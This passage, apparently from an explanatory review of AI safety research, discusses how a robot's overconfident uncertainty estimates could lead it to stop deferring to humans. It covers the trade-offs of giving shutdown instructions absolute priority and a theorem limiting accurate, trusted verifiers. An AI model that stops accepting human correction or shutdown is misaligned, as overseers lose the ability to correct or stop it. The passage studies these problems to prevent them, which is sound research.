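This is a good reply to the objection, but it does not cover every approximation. Variational methods that treat the unknowns as independent can make a real possibility look negligible. A robot with that overconfidence would stop asking. For this purpose, an approximation that overstates uncertainty is safer than one that understates it.

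Benavoli and colleagues raise another problem with how developers learn preferences. Developers usually ask people to pick the better of two answers, even when the person cannot compare them. Someone forced to choose may pick one answer today and the other tomorrow. A robot programmed to assume that one answer is always better will treat this inconsistency as poor judgment and place less value on asking that person. The researchers therefore want robots to allow for options that people cannot rank.

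Another proposal is to give an instruction to shut down absolute priority over any task. If obeying has only a finite value, a valuable enough task can outweigh it. But when outcomes are uncertain, a robot strictly following this rule would abandon any task, however useful, to raise its chance of obeying a later shutdown by one in a billion. It would also have to compare tiny probabilities accurately, and guaranteeing that accuracy is NP-hard.

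### Can a trusted system match human reasoning?

Panigrahy and Sharan (2025), in *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-level Reasoning*, prove that no AI system can have all three of these properties:

- Accurate: it never gives a wrong answer, though it may say "don't know".
- Trusted: some group of people assume that it is accurate.
- Human-level: it has at least some chance of solving every problem that a person can solve with a proof.

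The proof adapts arguments by Gödel and Alan Turing. Its simplest version is for a system A that always finishes and always gives the same answer to the same question:

1. Write a program G that runs A on the question "does G eventually stop?"
2. If A answers "yes", G runs forever. Otherwise, G stops at once.
3. An accurate A cannot answer "yes", because that answer would make itself false.
4. So G stops. Anyone who assumes that A is accurate can prove this, but A cannot give the answer.

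Extending A to handle G doesn't help, because there is a new program of the same kind that the extended system can't handle. The argument also works with time limits. For any number of steps T, there is a program that people who trust A can show, in a few lines, will not stop within T steps. An accurate A must output "don't know" unless it runs for nearly T steps itself.

The theorem does not show that people reason better than machines. People can solve the problem because G consults A and not them. Similarly, Alice cannot correctly answer the question "Will Alice answer 'no' to this question?", but a bystander can if she stays silent. Panigrahy and Sharan say they are not arguing that human reasoning is strictly superior.

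If a system is allowed to abstain, the theorem guarantees only that it must abstain on at least one problem. That problem may be of no interest outside the proof, so the system could still answer every question its users care about.

A system that sometimes errs is not accurate in this sense, so the main theorem does not apply to it. Panigrahy and Sharan prove another version for systems they call calibrated. If a calibrated system answers "halts" with some probability above zero, the program's true probability of halting must be within 0.25 of that probability. For any calibrated system that always finishes, there is a program that provably halts with a probability of at least 99% but on which the system always abstains.

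This condition is much stricter than ordinary calibration because it applies to every program separately. Ordinary calibration only has to hold on average, so a logical inductor can give sensible probabilities even to self-referential sentences.

The theorem also extends to checking whether programs ever do something harmful, so no accurate and trusted verifier can approve every program that people can prove safe. Guaranteed-safe AI does not need its verifier to approve every such program. The verifier can reject any system submitted without a valid proof, and developers can design systems, like the drug pump, so that they can be proved safe.
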